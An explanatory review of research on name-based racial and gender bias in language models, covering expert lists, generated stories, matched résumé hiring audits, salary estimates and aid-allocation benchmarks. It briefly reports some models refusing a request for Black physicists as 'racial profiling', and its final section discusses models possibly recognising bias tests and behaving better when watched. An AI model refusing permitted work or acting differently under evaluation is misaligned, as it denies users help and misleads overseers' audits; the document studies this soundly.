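Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested two Gemini 2.5 models with web search, which lets a model find people it didn't learn about in training. Search made little difference to the share of real names, which was already high. It tended to make the recommended physicists more alike in their careers, and it reduced the lists' gender and ethnic diversity. Parity with APS authors stayed about the same on most tasks.

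Search may favor scholars who are visible online, and these scholars may tend to be senior or based in richer countries. A search for "leading physicists" will also tend to find existing lists, so the model's answer could repeat the choices of whoever wrote them.

When prompts asked for equal numbers by gender or ethnicity, models produced lists that were more diverse on that attribute, but fewer of the names were real. A general request for diversity increased gender diversity but did not reliably increase ethnic diversity.

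Of the prompts about ethnicity, the one that asked only for Black physicists reduced accuracy the most, so someone trying to find overlooked Black physicists would get an especially unreliable list. Some models refused, calling the request racial profiling. The wording may have contributed to the refusals, because the prompt oddly asked for scientists with "perceived Black names" rather than for Black scientists.

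Mentioning a place also changes who appears. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, the third study in the series, Sanchez-Guzman, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) tested 43 models across six disciplines and found that the location in the prompt influenced diversity most. Prompts that mentioned Japan produced accurate but homogeneous lists of highly productive scholars, while lists for South Africa were less accurate. A user in Johannesburg who adds their location to get more relevant names may therefore have to check them more carefully.

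### Who helps and who needs help in a story

When a model lists experts, someone can always argue that it chose them on merit. That argument doesn't apply to fictional characters the model invents, because they have no publication record.

Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, in *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*, collected 500,000 very short stories from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. They wrote 100 prompts about school, work and personal relationships, and each model answered each prompt 1,000 times. The prompts described characters as American but did not mention race or gender. Half the prompts involved no difference in power, such as one for a story about a student "who excels in science class". The other half paired a capable or powerful character with a subordinate one, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one.

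The researchers inferred gender from pronouns and titles, and race from names. They split each name across racial groups according to how likely people with that name are to belong to each group, which is a sensible way to handle names that several groups share. A name that is 70% likely to belong to a White person and 20% likely to belong to a Black person adds 0.7 to the White count and 0.2 to the Black count. If a model chose names in proportion to how common they are among Americans, the totals should be close to the census figures.

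In the stories without a power difference, White characters made up 71.0% to 84.1% of the total, depending on the model and the setting. The median White share was 1.25 times the census share in stories about school and 1.34 times in stories about work. Every other racial group had a median share below its share of the population.

Part of this could come from models picking the most typical names. A model that nearly always calls an American doctor Sarah or John will under-represent every group in which those names are less common, even if it doesn't associate any race with being a better doctor. But this tendency alone wouldn't explain why some groups appear more often in one role than in the other.

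Shieh and colleagues compared the roles by dividing a group's share of the subordinate characters by its share of the dominant ones. A ratio above 1 means the group appears more often as the character who needs help or has less power. The table shows some of the median ratios across the five models.

| Characters | Setting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| White women | School | 0.25 |
| White men | Work | 0.69 |
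| Asian women | School | 0.45 |
| Asian women | Work | 3.75 |
| Asian women | Relationships | 2.18 |

White women made up four times as large a share of the star students as of the struggling ones. Asian women also did well at school, but at work they made up nearly four times as large a share of the subordinate characters as of the dominant ones. This fits Törnberg's finding that later models rated people with Asian-associated names as more intelligent but less suited to leadership.

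The order of the characters might explain some of the difference. In the example prompts that Shieh and colleagues give, the capable character comes first, and a model might use a very common name for the first character and a rarer one for the second. Rarer names more often belong to minority groups. But order can't easily explain why Asian women were mostly the capable characters at school and the subordinate ones at work.

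Minority characters appeared more often overall once the prompt included a subordinate role. An audit that only counted minority names would have recorded this as better representation, even though many of the additional characters were written as people receiving help.

The abstract describes models as "hundreds to thousands of times" more likely to omit or subordinate minority characters, far more than any of these medians. All five models date from 2023 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them. The stories are good evidence that models can assign roles along racial lines even when the prompt doesn't mention race, but they don't establish how often current models do this.

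### People the model never considers

A person's chance of appearing in an answer to an open request is the chance that they become a candidate, multiplied by the chance that the model then picks them. A test with a fixed list measures only the second chance, because the researcher has already chosen the candidates.

Suppose two groups are equally large and qualified, and a model considers half of one group but only a tenth of the other. If it then chooses fairly among those people, the first group will get five times as many places, even though a matched audit of the same model would find no gap.

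Across the 250,000 stories without a power difference, Shieh and colleagues found almost no names with more than a 10% likelihood of belonging to an American Indian or Alaska Native person. This left too few such characters to compare how the models portray them.

Users will rarely notice such an absence, because a list of five real and distinguished physicists doesn't show who else could have been on it. Raising the model's temperature, which makes its answers more random, doesn't help much. When Espín-Noboa and Méndez tried this, the names varied more from one answer to the next, but the mix of gender, ethnicity and prominence stayed largely the same.

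## Choosing among matched job applicants

An employer who asks a language model to choose between applicants gives it more guidance than someone who asks for the friendliest of eight names, because there is a particular job to fill and the résumés describe training and experience. But a job description rarely settles who is "more suitable". Suppose one nurse has worked for twelve years, and another has worked for six and spent two of those years running a ward. If the advertisement asks for "experience and leadership", the model still has to decide how much weight to give each.

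When two résumés are equally good, no sensible criterion favors either one. If a model has to pick one anyway, it should pick résumés from each group of names about half the time over many choices.

### Yes or no for one applicant at a time

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a matched résumé experiment with 14 language models in place of employers. They based the design closely on a 2022 study by Kline, Rose and Walters, who had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Gao and colleagues took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs at large American companies and made four pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs in all. The applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The models played a hiring manager,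 saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

The prompt gave the company, job title, place and date, but no duties or requirements, so each model applied its own standard for how good an applicant needed to be. GPT-3.5-turbo answered yes for 91% of applicants and GPT-oss-120b for 13%.

Only discordant pairs, in which one applicant gets a yes and the other a no, affect the gap in approval rates, because every other pair adds equally to both groups' rates. Of the 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo approved only the applicant with the White-associated name in 953 and only the one with the Black-associated name in 443. The gap is therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White-associated names.

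If race made no difference, the discordant pairs should split roughly evenly, like coin tosses. Gao and colleagues check this with McNemar's test:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are the two counts of discordant pairs. A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The value is about 186 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.6 for GPT-5.4-mini, whose counts are 871 and 904.

The table shows the gap for each model, subtracting the approval rate for Black-associated names from the rate for White-associated ones.

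| Model | Yes only to White-associated name | Yes only to Black-associated name | Discordant pairs | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | +2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | −0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 428 | 467 | 3.7% | −0.16 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | −0.16 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,099 | 1,183 | 9.5% | −0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 926 | 1,016 | 8.1% | −0.37 |
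| Grok 4.1 Fast | 786 | 881 | 6.9% | −0.40 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 381 | 527 | 3.8% | −0.61 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | −0.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 404 | 571 | 4.1% | −0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 985 | 1,234 | 9.2% | −1.04 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 543 | 792 | 5.6% | −1.04 |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | 5.9% | −1.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | −3.01 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, is the oldest of the 14 models and the only one that favoured White-associated names. Seven of the later models clearly favoured Black-associated names. Gemini and Grok leaned the same way, but their results were not significant after correcting for testing 14 models. The other four had no clear gap between the two groups of names.

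A gap near zero doesn't mean a model ignored the names. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers in 7.4% of pairs, more than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but the differences almost cancelled out. Some of them may be random, because a model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero, and Gao and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

Gao and colleagues note that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is larger than the 1.6 percentage points that Kline, Rose and Walters found among real employers. But the two gaps aren't directly comparable, because employers contact a far smaller share of applicants than GPT-3.5-turbo approved. The model rejected roughly 10% of applicants with Black-associated names and 8% of those with White-associated names, so it was about a quarter more likely to reject applicants in the first group.

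### How firm the reversal is

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first moved models away from the pro-White patterns in their training text, then past neutral, and more recently back towards neutral. The results for newer models are fairly strong evidence that they rarely favour White-associated names over Black-associated ones in this kind of rating. The 19 models in Törnberg's study, which used different texts and a different list of names, also rated Black-associated names as more hireable.

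The evidence for a trend across generations is much weaker, because only one model represents 2023. Other models from that year may not have shared its bias. A 2023 test by Veldanda and others found no detectable racial or gender bias in a small number of models, although Gao and colleagues criticise the test for using résumés that differed in more than the name.

Models from the same generation can also differ widely. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B in the same year, yet their gaps differ by 2.85 points. That is slightly more than the 2.73-point difference between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, the change that Gao and colleagues treat as the reversal. Size or some other difference between the models could matter as much as age.

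Gao and colleagues also compared male and female names on 13 of the models, using 48,048 pairs per model. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, ten models favoured women by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two had no clear gap. They report that models which favour Black-associated names also tend to favour women, and take this as a sign that one kind of training produced both effects. But that correlation depends on GPT-3.5-turbo. Among the other 12 models, the race and gender gaps in their tables have a correlation of about −0.07, which is practically none.

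GPT-oss-120b approved 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the prompt was the same and the applicants were similar. This difference is hard to explain, and its size makes the model's tiny racial gap difficult to trust.

### Picking one of two applicants

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which applicant was more qualified. The CVs in a pair were not identical, so Rozado ran each pair again with the names swapped so that any stronger CV would help each gender once.

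The test covered 70 professions and produced 30,690 usable choices. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 significantly favoured women. They chose the first applicant 63.5% of the time, and only one model, a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, preferred the second.

The position effect is about twice the gender effect in log-odds (0.55 compared with 0.28). If the two add together, as in the equation given earlier, a woman would be chosen about 70% of the time when listed first and 43% when listed second.

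When the models scored the same CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, the difference between men and women nearly disappeared. Women averaged 0.09 standard deviations higher, and no individual model showed a significant difference. Bai and colleagues found a similar contrast when GPT-4 had to divide two assignments between two people.

As a check, Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B". The models slightly favoured A, with 52.3% of choices, but the gender difference disappeared once Rozado alternated the labels between the CVs that had carried male and female names. The names therefore very likely caused the difference. Adding a line that stated each applicant's gender raised women's share of choices to 58.9%.

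The women's advantage tended to be larger in professions that employ more women in the United States, with a correlation of 0.48. So the models seem to combine a general preference for women with a stereotype about which jobs women do, and only the stereotype resembles a traditional hiring bias.

Rozado tested race, which that experiment did not, in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. In it, 20 models chose between two people in 24 situations, including promotions, layoffs, mortgages and evictions. Each person's file stated an ethnicity and had a name common in that group, and Rozado again swapped these details between files.

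For desirable outcomes, the models chose White candidates slightly less often than Asian, Black and Hispanic ones (effect size 0.035, where 0 means no association). This difference disappeared when the files contained names without an ethnicity label. For undesirable outcomes, no model showed a significant difference. The models chose women for 56.4% of the desirable outcomes when the files stated gender, and for 54.1% when only names suggested it.

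This is better evidence about choices than the yes-or-no test, and it shows no sign of a preference for White candidates. It may still miss one, because Rozado used the most common names in each ethnic group. Names common among Black Americans may also be common among White Americans, so they may have signalled race only weakly. The files also differed in substance, which gave the models something relevant to compare.

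### Position effects that change with quality

Rozado's figure of 63.5% suggests that coming first is usually an advantage. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) report in *Fragile Preferences* that whether it helps depends on how good the applicants are. They wrote résumés at four levels of quality for engineers, nurses, journalists and estate agents, then asked three models to pick the stronger of two from the same level. The table shows how often each model picked the first résumé when both applicants had names of the same gender.

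| Model | Best | Good | Mediocre | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |

When given two weak applicants, all three models always chose the second. Yin and colleagues suggest that a model compares each applicant with an internal standard and exaggerates how far the first one is above or below it. They acknowledge that this doesn't easily explain their results with three applicants, where GPT-4o-mini often chose the middle one.

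A model that always chooses the first of two equal résumés may only be breaking a tie. A position effect is more serious if it overrides a real preference. To tell these cases apart, Yin and colleagues raised the temperature and repeated each comparison 600 times in both orders. The model preferred one résumé in five of the 12 pairs. The clearest case was Llama 3 8B, which chose one mediocre résumé over another 66% of the time. At a low temperature, a strong position effect can hide such a preference and make the model choose whichever résumé is in the favored position.

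Averaging over both orders can't recover a preference that position hides completely, but repeating the question at a higher temperature can.

### Preferences for particular names

*Fragile Preferences* also complicates any test that uses names to represent groups. Its 30 applicants, 15 male and 15 female, all had common names that Yin and colleagues selected as White American. In comparisons of three applicants, each name would have won about 32 times if names made no difference. Claude 3 Haiku chose Christopher Taylor 62 times and Nicole Harris 8 times. In head-to-head comparisons with every other feature balanced, it chose Christopher Taylor over Andrew Harris 82 times out of 128.

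Race and gender can't explain a preference for one White man's name over another. Age or class might, or the name may have appeared in more favourable contexts in Claude 3 Haiku's training data. Yin and colleagues did not identify the cause, but they checked that the preference came from the name and not from the accompanying address or email.

GPT-4o-mini appeared to favour no name, choosing each between 24 and 38 times. That is more even than chance would normally produce, probably because position decided most of its choices and every applicant took every position equally often. In pairwise comparisons, where Yin and colleagues looked only at résumés of similar appeal, GPT-4o-mini did show a small preference among the men's names.

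Preferences like these could be mistaken for racial bias if a test uses only a few names per group. Gao and colleagues' margins of error account for the repeated use of job advertisements, but not of names. The choice of names is unlikely to explain the larger gaps or the agreement across so many models, but it could more easily explain a half-point gap in a single model.

### A hiring tool that never sees a name

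All these experiments used invented applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied recommendations about real ones, using data on 3.4 million people who made 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company whose software scores applicants on short online games meant to measure traits such as planning, altruism and willingness to take risks.

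For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The employer doesn't have to say what makes a good analyst, because the criterion is resemblance to its current analysts. The software is not a language model and doesn't read names or résumés.

Bommasani and colleagues applied the "four-fifths rule" that American regulators use to spot possible discrimination. The rule divides a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and a ratio below 0.8 warrants scrutiny if the difference is also statistically significant. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold.

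Examining each job separately gave a different result. After a correction for the number of tests, 10.6% of positions failed the rule for Black applicants and 5.3% failed it for Asian applicants, compared with 0.5% for White applicants. The failing positions received 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. If every group applying to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the group with the highest rate, about 41,000 more applications from Black and Asian people would have gone forward.

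Pooling results across jobs can hide such gaps because a preference for a group in some jobs can offset a preference against it in others. In an invented example, a model recommends 60% of Black and 50% of White applicants for a warehouse job, but 30% and 40% for a finance job. If each group is split evenly between the two jobs, the pooled rate is 45% for both groups, even though the Black rate for the finance job is only 0.75 times the White rate. Gao and colleagues combine thousands of advertisements into one gap per model and give no breakdown by occupation, so GPT-5.4-mini's near-zero average might conceal opposite preferences in different jobs.

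The pymetrics results can't show that equally suitable people got different answers, because nobody matched the applicants and Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well any of them would have done the job. They also could not establish that the employers broke the law. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, so the researchers expect their totals are too low.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers themselves, concludes that such tools "increase racial bias". The study can't establish an increase because it has no comparison with how the same employers would have screened the same people without the software. The summary also says that 26% of Black applicants applied to a failing position, but 26% is the share of their applications, and the share of applicants is 31%.

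When employers use the same supplier, the same people can also be rejected repeatedly. Of applicants to ten positions screened by pymetrics, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the ten decisions had been independent. In the field data from Kline, Rose and Walters, by contrast, repeated rejections were about as common as independent decisions would produce. A language model that consistently preferred certain names could have an effect similar to a shared supplier's if many employers relied on it, because an applicant without such a name would be at a disadvantage with each of them.

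### The same résumé with a different salary

A model that invites two applicants to interview equally often may still treat them differently in other ways. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) used 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six groups: Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American and White. Five models estimated a salary, suggested jobs and wrote a short recommendation for every version. Each model did this once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with training in fairness.

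When the models considered the whole profile, the male versions had higher average salaries in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. This does not necessarily contradict the preference for women that Gao et al. and Rozado found, because the researchers had given the male and female versions different stereotyped descriptions as well as different names and pronouns. For example, a man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic".

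Keita and colleagues tested the two influences separately on 300 of the résumés with four of the models. The male-coded descriptions raised the salary in every model and both roles. A male name, title and pronouns raised it by 1.2% to 1.5% in three models in the recruiter's role, but raised it in only one model in the expert's role. The name, title and pronouns made no significant difference for GPT-4o-mini in either role. Its higher salaries for men therefore came mainly from the descriptions and don't conflict with its preference for women in the interview test.

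The results for DeepSeek are harder to reconcile. In the role of a recruiter, the model estimated higher salaries for male names even when the descriptions were the same, whereas the version that Gao and colleagues tested approved women more often. The two studies may have used different versions. A model could also invite more women to interview but suggest paying them less. Keita and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier experiment by Karvonen and Marks, in which some models favoured Black and female candidates for interviews by up to 12 percentage points.

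The racial differences in salary were much less consistent. Of 30 comparisons between groups in the recruiter's role, significant differences appeared in 19 for GPT-3.5, 17 for GPT-4o-mini, 16 for DeepSeek, 5 for Mistral and none for Llama. On average, the Asian versions ranked highest and the White and Native American versions lowest.

That order is hard to interpret because each version included a line about memberships and, for some groups, a language, which a model could treat as a qualification. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the groups, the models recognised at least 98.5% of the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 48% of the Native American and 8% of the White versions. The low-ranked versions may simply have been those with the least distinctive extra line.

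The written recommendations used a larger share of warm adjectives for women than for men, but mostly because the models repeated words already in the profiles. There was no clear pattern between racial groups. Of 130 comparisons of warm and assertive language in the expert's role, 48 were significant, of which 27 followed stereotypes and 21 went against them.

### Has racial bias faded, or moved?

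Compared with earlier research, the newer results look like a real change. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models, which match résumés to job descriptions by converting the texts to numbers and comparing them. According to Rozado, those models favoured White-associated names and disadvantaged Black men. In the newer tests of chat models, Black-associated names mostly do as well as White-associated ones or slightly better, whether the models rate applicants or choose between them. If so, the old bias has faded or reversed, leaving a smaller preference in the other direction, which is also unequal treatment.

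The opposing view is that racial bias persists wherever developers haven't looked for it. Gao and colleagues compared only Black- and White-associated names, so their study doesn't show how the same models treat Hispanic, Asian or Arab applicants. The models in Törnberg's study gave Hispanic-associated names no advantage in hireability and rated African American English much lower than standard English. The pymetrics results show that software can produce racial gaps even when its input contains no names. Employers may also keep using older systems long after researchers have moved on to newer ones.

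For Black-associated names on otherwise identical résumés, the evidence better supports the first reading. That reading doesn't extend to every hiring tool or every sign of race. The second reading is strongest in those other cases, although much of its evidence comes from different kinds of software or from unmatched applicants.

A newer experiment suggests that names can also matter without favouring any group. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) put names from eight combinations of race and gender on the same résumés. Two models scored each applicant's fit for a job from 1 to 10. When the models read the résumés directly, average scores still differed significantly between the groups.

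The researchers also had Gemma summarize each applicant, and asked the two models to score only the summary's final sentence, which assessed the applicant's suitability. GPT-4o-mini no longer gave any group a significant advantage, but its individual scores became less stable, which an audit comparing only group averages would have missed. Across the eight names, scores for the same résumé differed by at least two points in 14.0% of cases, compared with 5.4% when GPT-4o-mini read the résumé itself.

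In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name changed the tone of the final sentence a lot, running the model again with the old name also changed the tone a lot. Nghiem and colleagues therefore suggest running each application twice and having a person review those with changed results, which an employer can do without knowing or guessing anyone's race.

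## How the form of the question changes the result

Researchers have reported bias both for and against minority applicants in the same model, GPT-3.5. Their studies used different names, materials and questions, so comparing them can't show which difference changed the result. Two experiments published in 2026 kept the names the same and varied the form of the question. In one, the form changed which groups the models favoured, while in the other, the models showed no reliable preference with any form of the question.

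### Rating, ranking and funding the same requests

For *FairFund-Bench*, Martin Lukk wrote 75 short appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education costs, modelled on 1.3 million American GoFundMe fundraising campaigns. Each appeal appeared under names associated with men and women from four racial groups, for a total of 600 requests. Lukk tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

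Each model rated requests one at a time for "funding priority", from 1 to 5. It also ranked sets of two, four or five requests by priority, and divided $10,000 among the requests in each set. Except in a side test, the prompts didn't say whether priority meant need, merit or something else.

The table compares each group with White names. A plus sign means better treatment, and the brackets give 95% intervals.

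| Names | Rating, in points | Ranking, in positions |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) | No clear difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | −0.044 (−0.090 to 0.002) |
| Asian | +0.05 (0.005 to 0.09) | −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) |

Lukk concludes that the form of the question changes the direction of bias, but this is clear only for Asian names, which gained when the models rated each request on its own and lost when they ranked requests side by side. Black names lost their advantage in the rankings but did not fall behind, and the interval for Hispanic names just includes zero. The ratings showed no clear difference between men and women.

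All of these effects are small. An advantage of 0.09 points amounts to one extra point in about every 11 ratings. A penalty of 0.067 positions is equivalent to swapping an Asian name with the White name just below it in about one list out of 30.

### Transparent and disguised audits

Lukk presented the sets in two ways. In a transparent audit, the requests are identical except for the cue under test, so a racial comparison uses the same appeal under four names. In a disguised audit, the requests also differ in other ways, which makes the racial contrast harder to notice.

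A disguised audit needs careful balancing, because a model might prefer one request for good reasons. Lukk rotated names, requests and positions as follows.

| Version | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, request 1 | Black, request 2 | Hispanic, request 3 | Asian, request 4 |
| 2 | Black, request 3 | White, request 4 | Asian, request 1 | Hispanic, request 2 |
| 3 | Hispanic, request 4 | Asian, request 3 | White, request 2 | Black, request 1 |
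| 4 | Asian, request 2 | Hispanic, request 1 | Black, request 4 | White, request 3 |

Across the four versions, every group gets each request once and each position once. If request 2 is the most urgent, all four groups benefit equally, and any remaining gap between groups comes from the names or chance.

The models divided money very differently under the two designs. In the transparent sets where only race or gender varied, the median model split the $10,000 equally every time. The main exception was Grok 4.20, which did so in only about a third of the racial sets. In the disguised sets, the median model split the money equally 2% of the time for race and 28% for gender. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121, and the average gender gap from $25 to $102.

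Each racial set had four claimants, so the average share was $2,500 and a gap of $121 is about 5% of that. Claimants' descriptions of themselves had a larger effect. They received $469 more on average when their hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, than when it followed from their own choice.

The average gap rose from $36 to $121, but both figures average the size of each model's gap and ignore its direction, so they don't show which groups gained or whether the models agreed. At least half the models split essentially every transparent racial set equally and had no gap there, so a few exceptions produced most of the $36.

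Chance also contributes more to the disguised figure. A model that awards everyone the same sum has a gap of exactly zero, but a model that awards different sums for different requests will show some gap by chance, and chance gaps in opposite directions don't cancel when they are averaged as absolute values. For example, if a hypothetical model ignored race but its awards varied with a standard deviation of $500 for reasons that the balancing doesn't remove, chance alone would produce an average gap of about $50 to $60 over the 120 disguised racial sets that each model received. Some of the increase may therefore be noise.

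Morla and colleagues made a related mistake in an early draft of their work. They divided the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups by the difference between two runs of the same prompt, got a ratio of about 2.4, and interpreted it as a substantial disparity. But the range of six random numbers averages 2.25 times the difference between two, so an unbiased model would have produced nearly the same ratio.

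### A larger test finds no reliable gap

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether Lukk's reversal extends to hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 applications in each field from the benchmark by Morla and colleagues and put Lukk's 40 names on them. They then sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

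The models rated each application from 1 to 5, gave a yes or no, and ranked applications in sets of four. Here too the rating and ranking prompts asked for "priority" without defining it. Vohra and Ravikiran, unlike Lukk, told the models that they could give applications equal ranks.

The study included 36 planned comparisons, which set Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White names, and women against men, in three fields and three forms of question. None was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The main comparison, fixed in advance, was whether the gap between Black and White names in hiring changed between rating and ranking. The estimated change was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

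The ratings still favored Black names, as Lukk's did, by 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 in lending, about half of Lukk's 0.09. Either result would have been significant on its own. Morla and colleagues, who scored the same hiring applications from 0 to 100 with four models, found that White men's names scored lowest in every test that remained significant after correction. Törnberg's biographies and the matched résumés of Gao, Jiang and Yan point the same way. A small advantage for Black names when models judge people one at a time is therefore plausible, though this experiment alone doesn't establish it.

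In the rankings, the order in which candidates were listed had at least as much effect as any demographic cue. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 positions (interval 0.03 to 0.18), or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference. Vohra and Ravikiran compared the two effects directly but could not establish that listing order mattered more, because the largest demographic difference was one of twelve noisy estimates and is itself uncertain.

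### What the null result excludes

A test that finds no bias may be too weak to detect it, so Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps of known size to the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. A gap of 0.50 was estimated at 0.48, and one of 0.25 at 0.19. Gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 were estimated at 0.08 and 0.03, but with intervals that included zero. The method can therefore detect a large bias, but the gaps in dispute are small, and it may miss them.

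For those they used an equivalence test, which assumes that a meaningful gap exists unless the data rule it out. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest gap worth worrying about. Vohra and Ravikiran set it at 0.067 positions for rankings, the size of Lukk's penalty for Asian names. The test succeeds if the whole 90% interval lies between −0.067 and 0.067.

Their original 150 sets of hiring applications were too few, so they added 600 more. With all 750, the estimated gap between Black and White names was 0.008 positions in favour of Black names, with a standard error of 0.027. The interval is

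0.008 ± 1.645 × 0.027, or about −0.036 to 0.052

Both ends of the interval fall inside the margin, so the data rule out a penalty as large as 0.067 in hiring. Vohra and Ravikiran disclose that they decided to collect the extra sets after seeing the first result.

No sets were added for lending or triage. A ranking gap would have to be at least 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage to have an 80% chance of being detected, so a penalty of 0.067 positions could easily exist in either field and be missed.

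The hiring result also covers less than it might seem to. The margin is based on the penalty Lukk found for Asian names, but the tight interval is for Black names, which Lukk had not found to be penalized in rankings. The extra sets also included Asian names, but Vohra and Ravikiran report only the comparison between Black and White names for the enlarged sample, so they give no equally precise result for the Asian-name penalty that started the dispute.

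In all three fields, the ratings rule out an advantage for Black names as large as Lukk's 0.09 points, though only narrowly in hiring, where the upper bound is 0.084.

### Why the two results can both be right

The simplest explanation for the experiments' differing results is the ban on ties. A model that must rank four otherwise identical applications has to base the order on something, and a name is one of the few things available. Vohra and Ravikiran suggest that the ban may explain part of Lukk's reversal.

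The ban on ties can't be the whole explanation. A separate recalculation for each design put Lukk's penalty for Asian names at 0.050 positions in the transparent sets and 0.075 in the disguised ones. The models seem to have had little tendency to tie in the disguised sets. They broke the rules by giving equal ranks in only 0.06% of them, and when the rules let them treat everyone equally by splitting the money, the median model did so 2% of the time. Allowing ties would probably have changed few of those rankings.

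Differences in quality may be a better explanation. Lukk wrote the disguised requests to be roughly interchangeable, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran chose applications from four levels of quality. A slight preference changes the order only among items of nearly equal quality, so names had less chance to affect the ranking in Vohra and Ravikiran's design.

The materials may also affect the result. When Vohra and Ravikiran ran Lukk's original aid requests on their five models, Asian names fell 0.064 positions behind, almost exactly Lukk's figure. But the interval, −0.173 to 0.044, includes zero, so the rerun matches the direction of Lukk's result but doesn't confirm that the penalty exists in these models.

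Neither experiment tested a forced choice between bare names, such as when a user lists eight names and demands an order. When the applications in a set were identical, Vohra and Ravikiran's models gave every applicant the same rank, so we don't know whom they would have put first if they had to choose. When the applications differed, the models had relevant facts to go on.

There is evidence that asking a model to choose between people brings out more bias. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, rewrote standard bias tests so that models either judged one group at a time or chose between two. In one test, about who should get something desirable, Llama 3.1 70B showed no preference between men and women when it judged them separately, but picked the woman nearly nine times in ten when it had to choose. Preferences by race and religion were also stronger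 in the comparisons, with some exceptions.

The difference between the two forms disappeared when the prompt contained enough information to settle the answer. That fits both 2026 experiments fairly well, and it suggests that detecting no bias in applications of varied quality is weak evidence of how a model would treat a list of names with no other information.

### Why models treat identical people equally

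Lukk considers three explanations for the equal splits. The models may infer that they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would. They may have learned a standard response to prompts that look like familiar bias tests, without inferring the purpose. Or an equal split may be the right answer, since two people with the same need deserve the same money.

Lukk argues that the models split the money equally specifically in response to race and gender, because they almost never did so when the requests differed only in the cause of the hardship (the median was 3%). This is weak evidence because the cause of someone's hardship, unlike their name, is arguably relevant to who should get help. A fairer control would vary another irrelevant detail.

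Some of Vohra and Ravikiran's sets used four names from the same group and varied only a hobby or a neighbourhood. In a separate session, they also showed each model a request it had received and asked what the request was for. The models answered once by choosing from a list of purposes, which included a test of fairness, and once in their own words.

| What differed between the four applications | Tied | Called a fairness test, from a list | Called a fairness test, in own words |
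|---|---|---|---|
| Racially associated names only | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| A hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Racially associated names and quality | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Quality, with names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models gave tied ranks to applicants who differed only in a hobby as reliably as to applicants who differed only in race. This favours the simplest explanation, that models give equal ranks to people who are equal in every way that matters. But the models also described the hobby sets as fairness tests 89% of the time, so they may have tied the applicants because they recognised a test. These results cannot separate the two explanations, because every set with otherwise identical applicants was also recognisable as a test.

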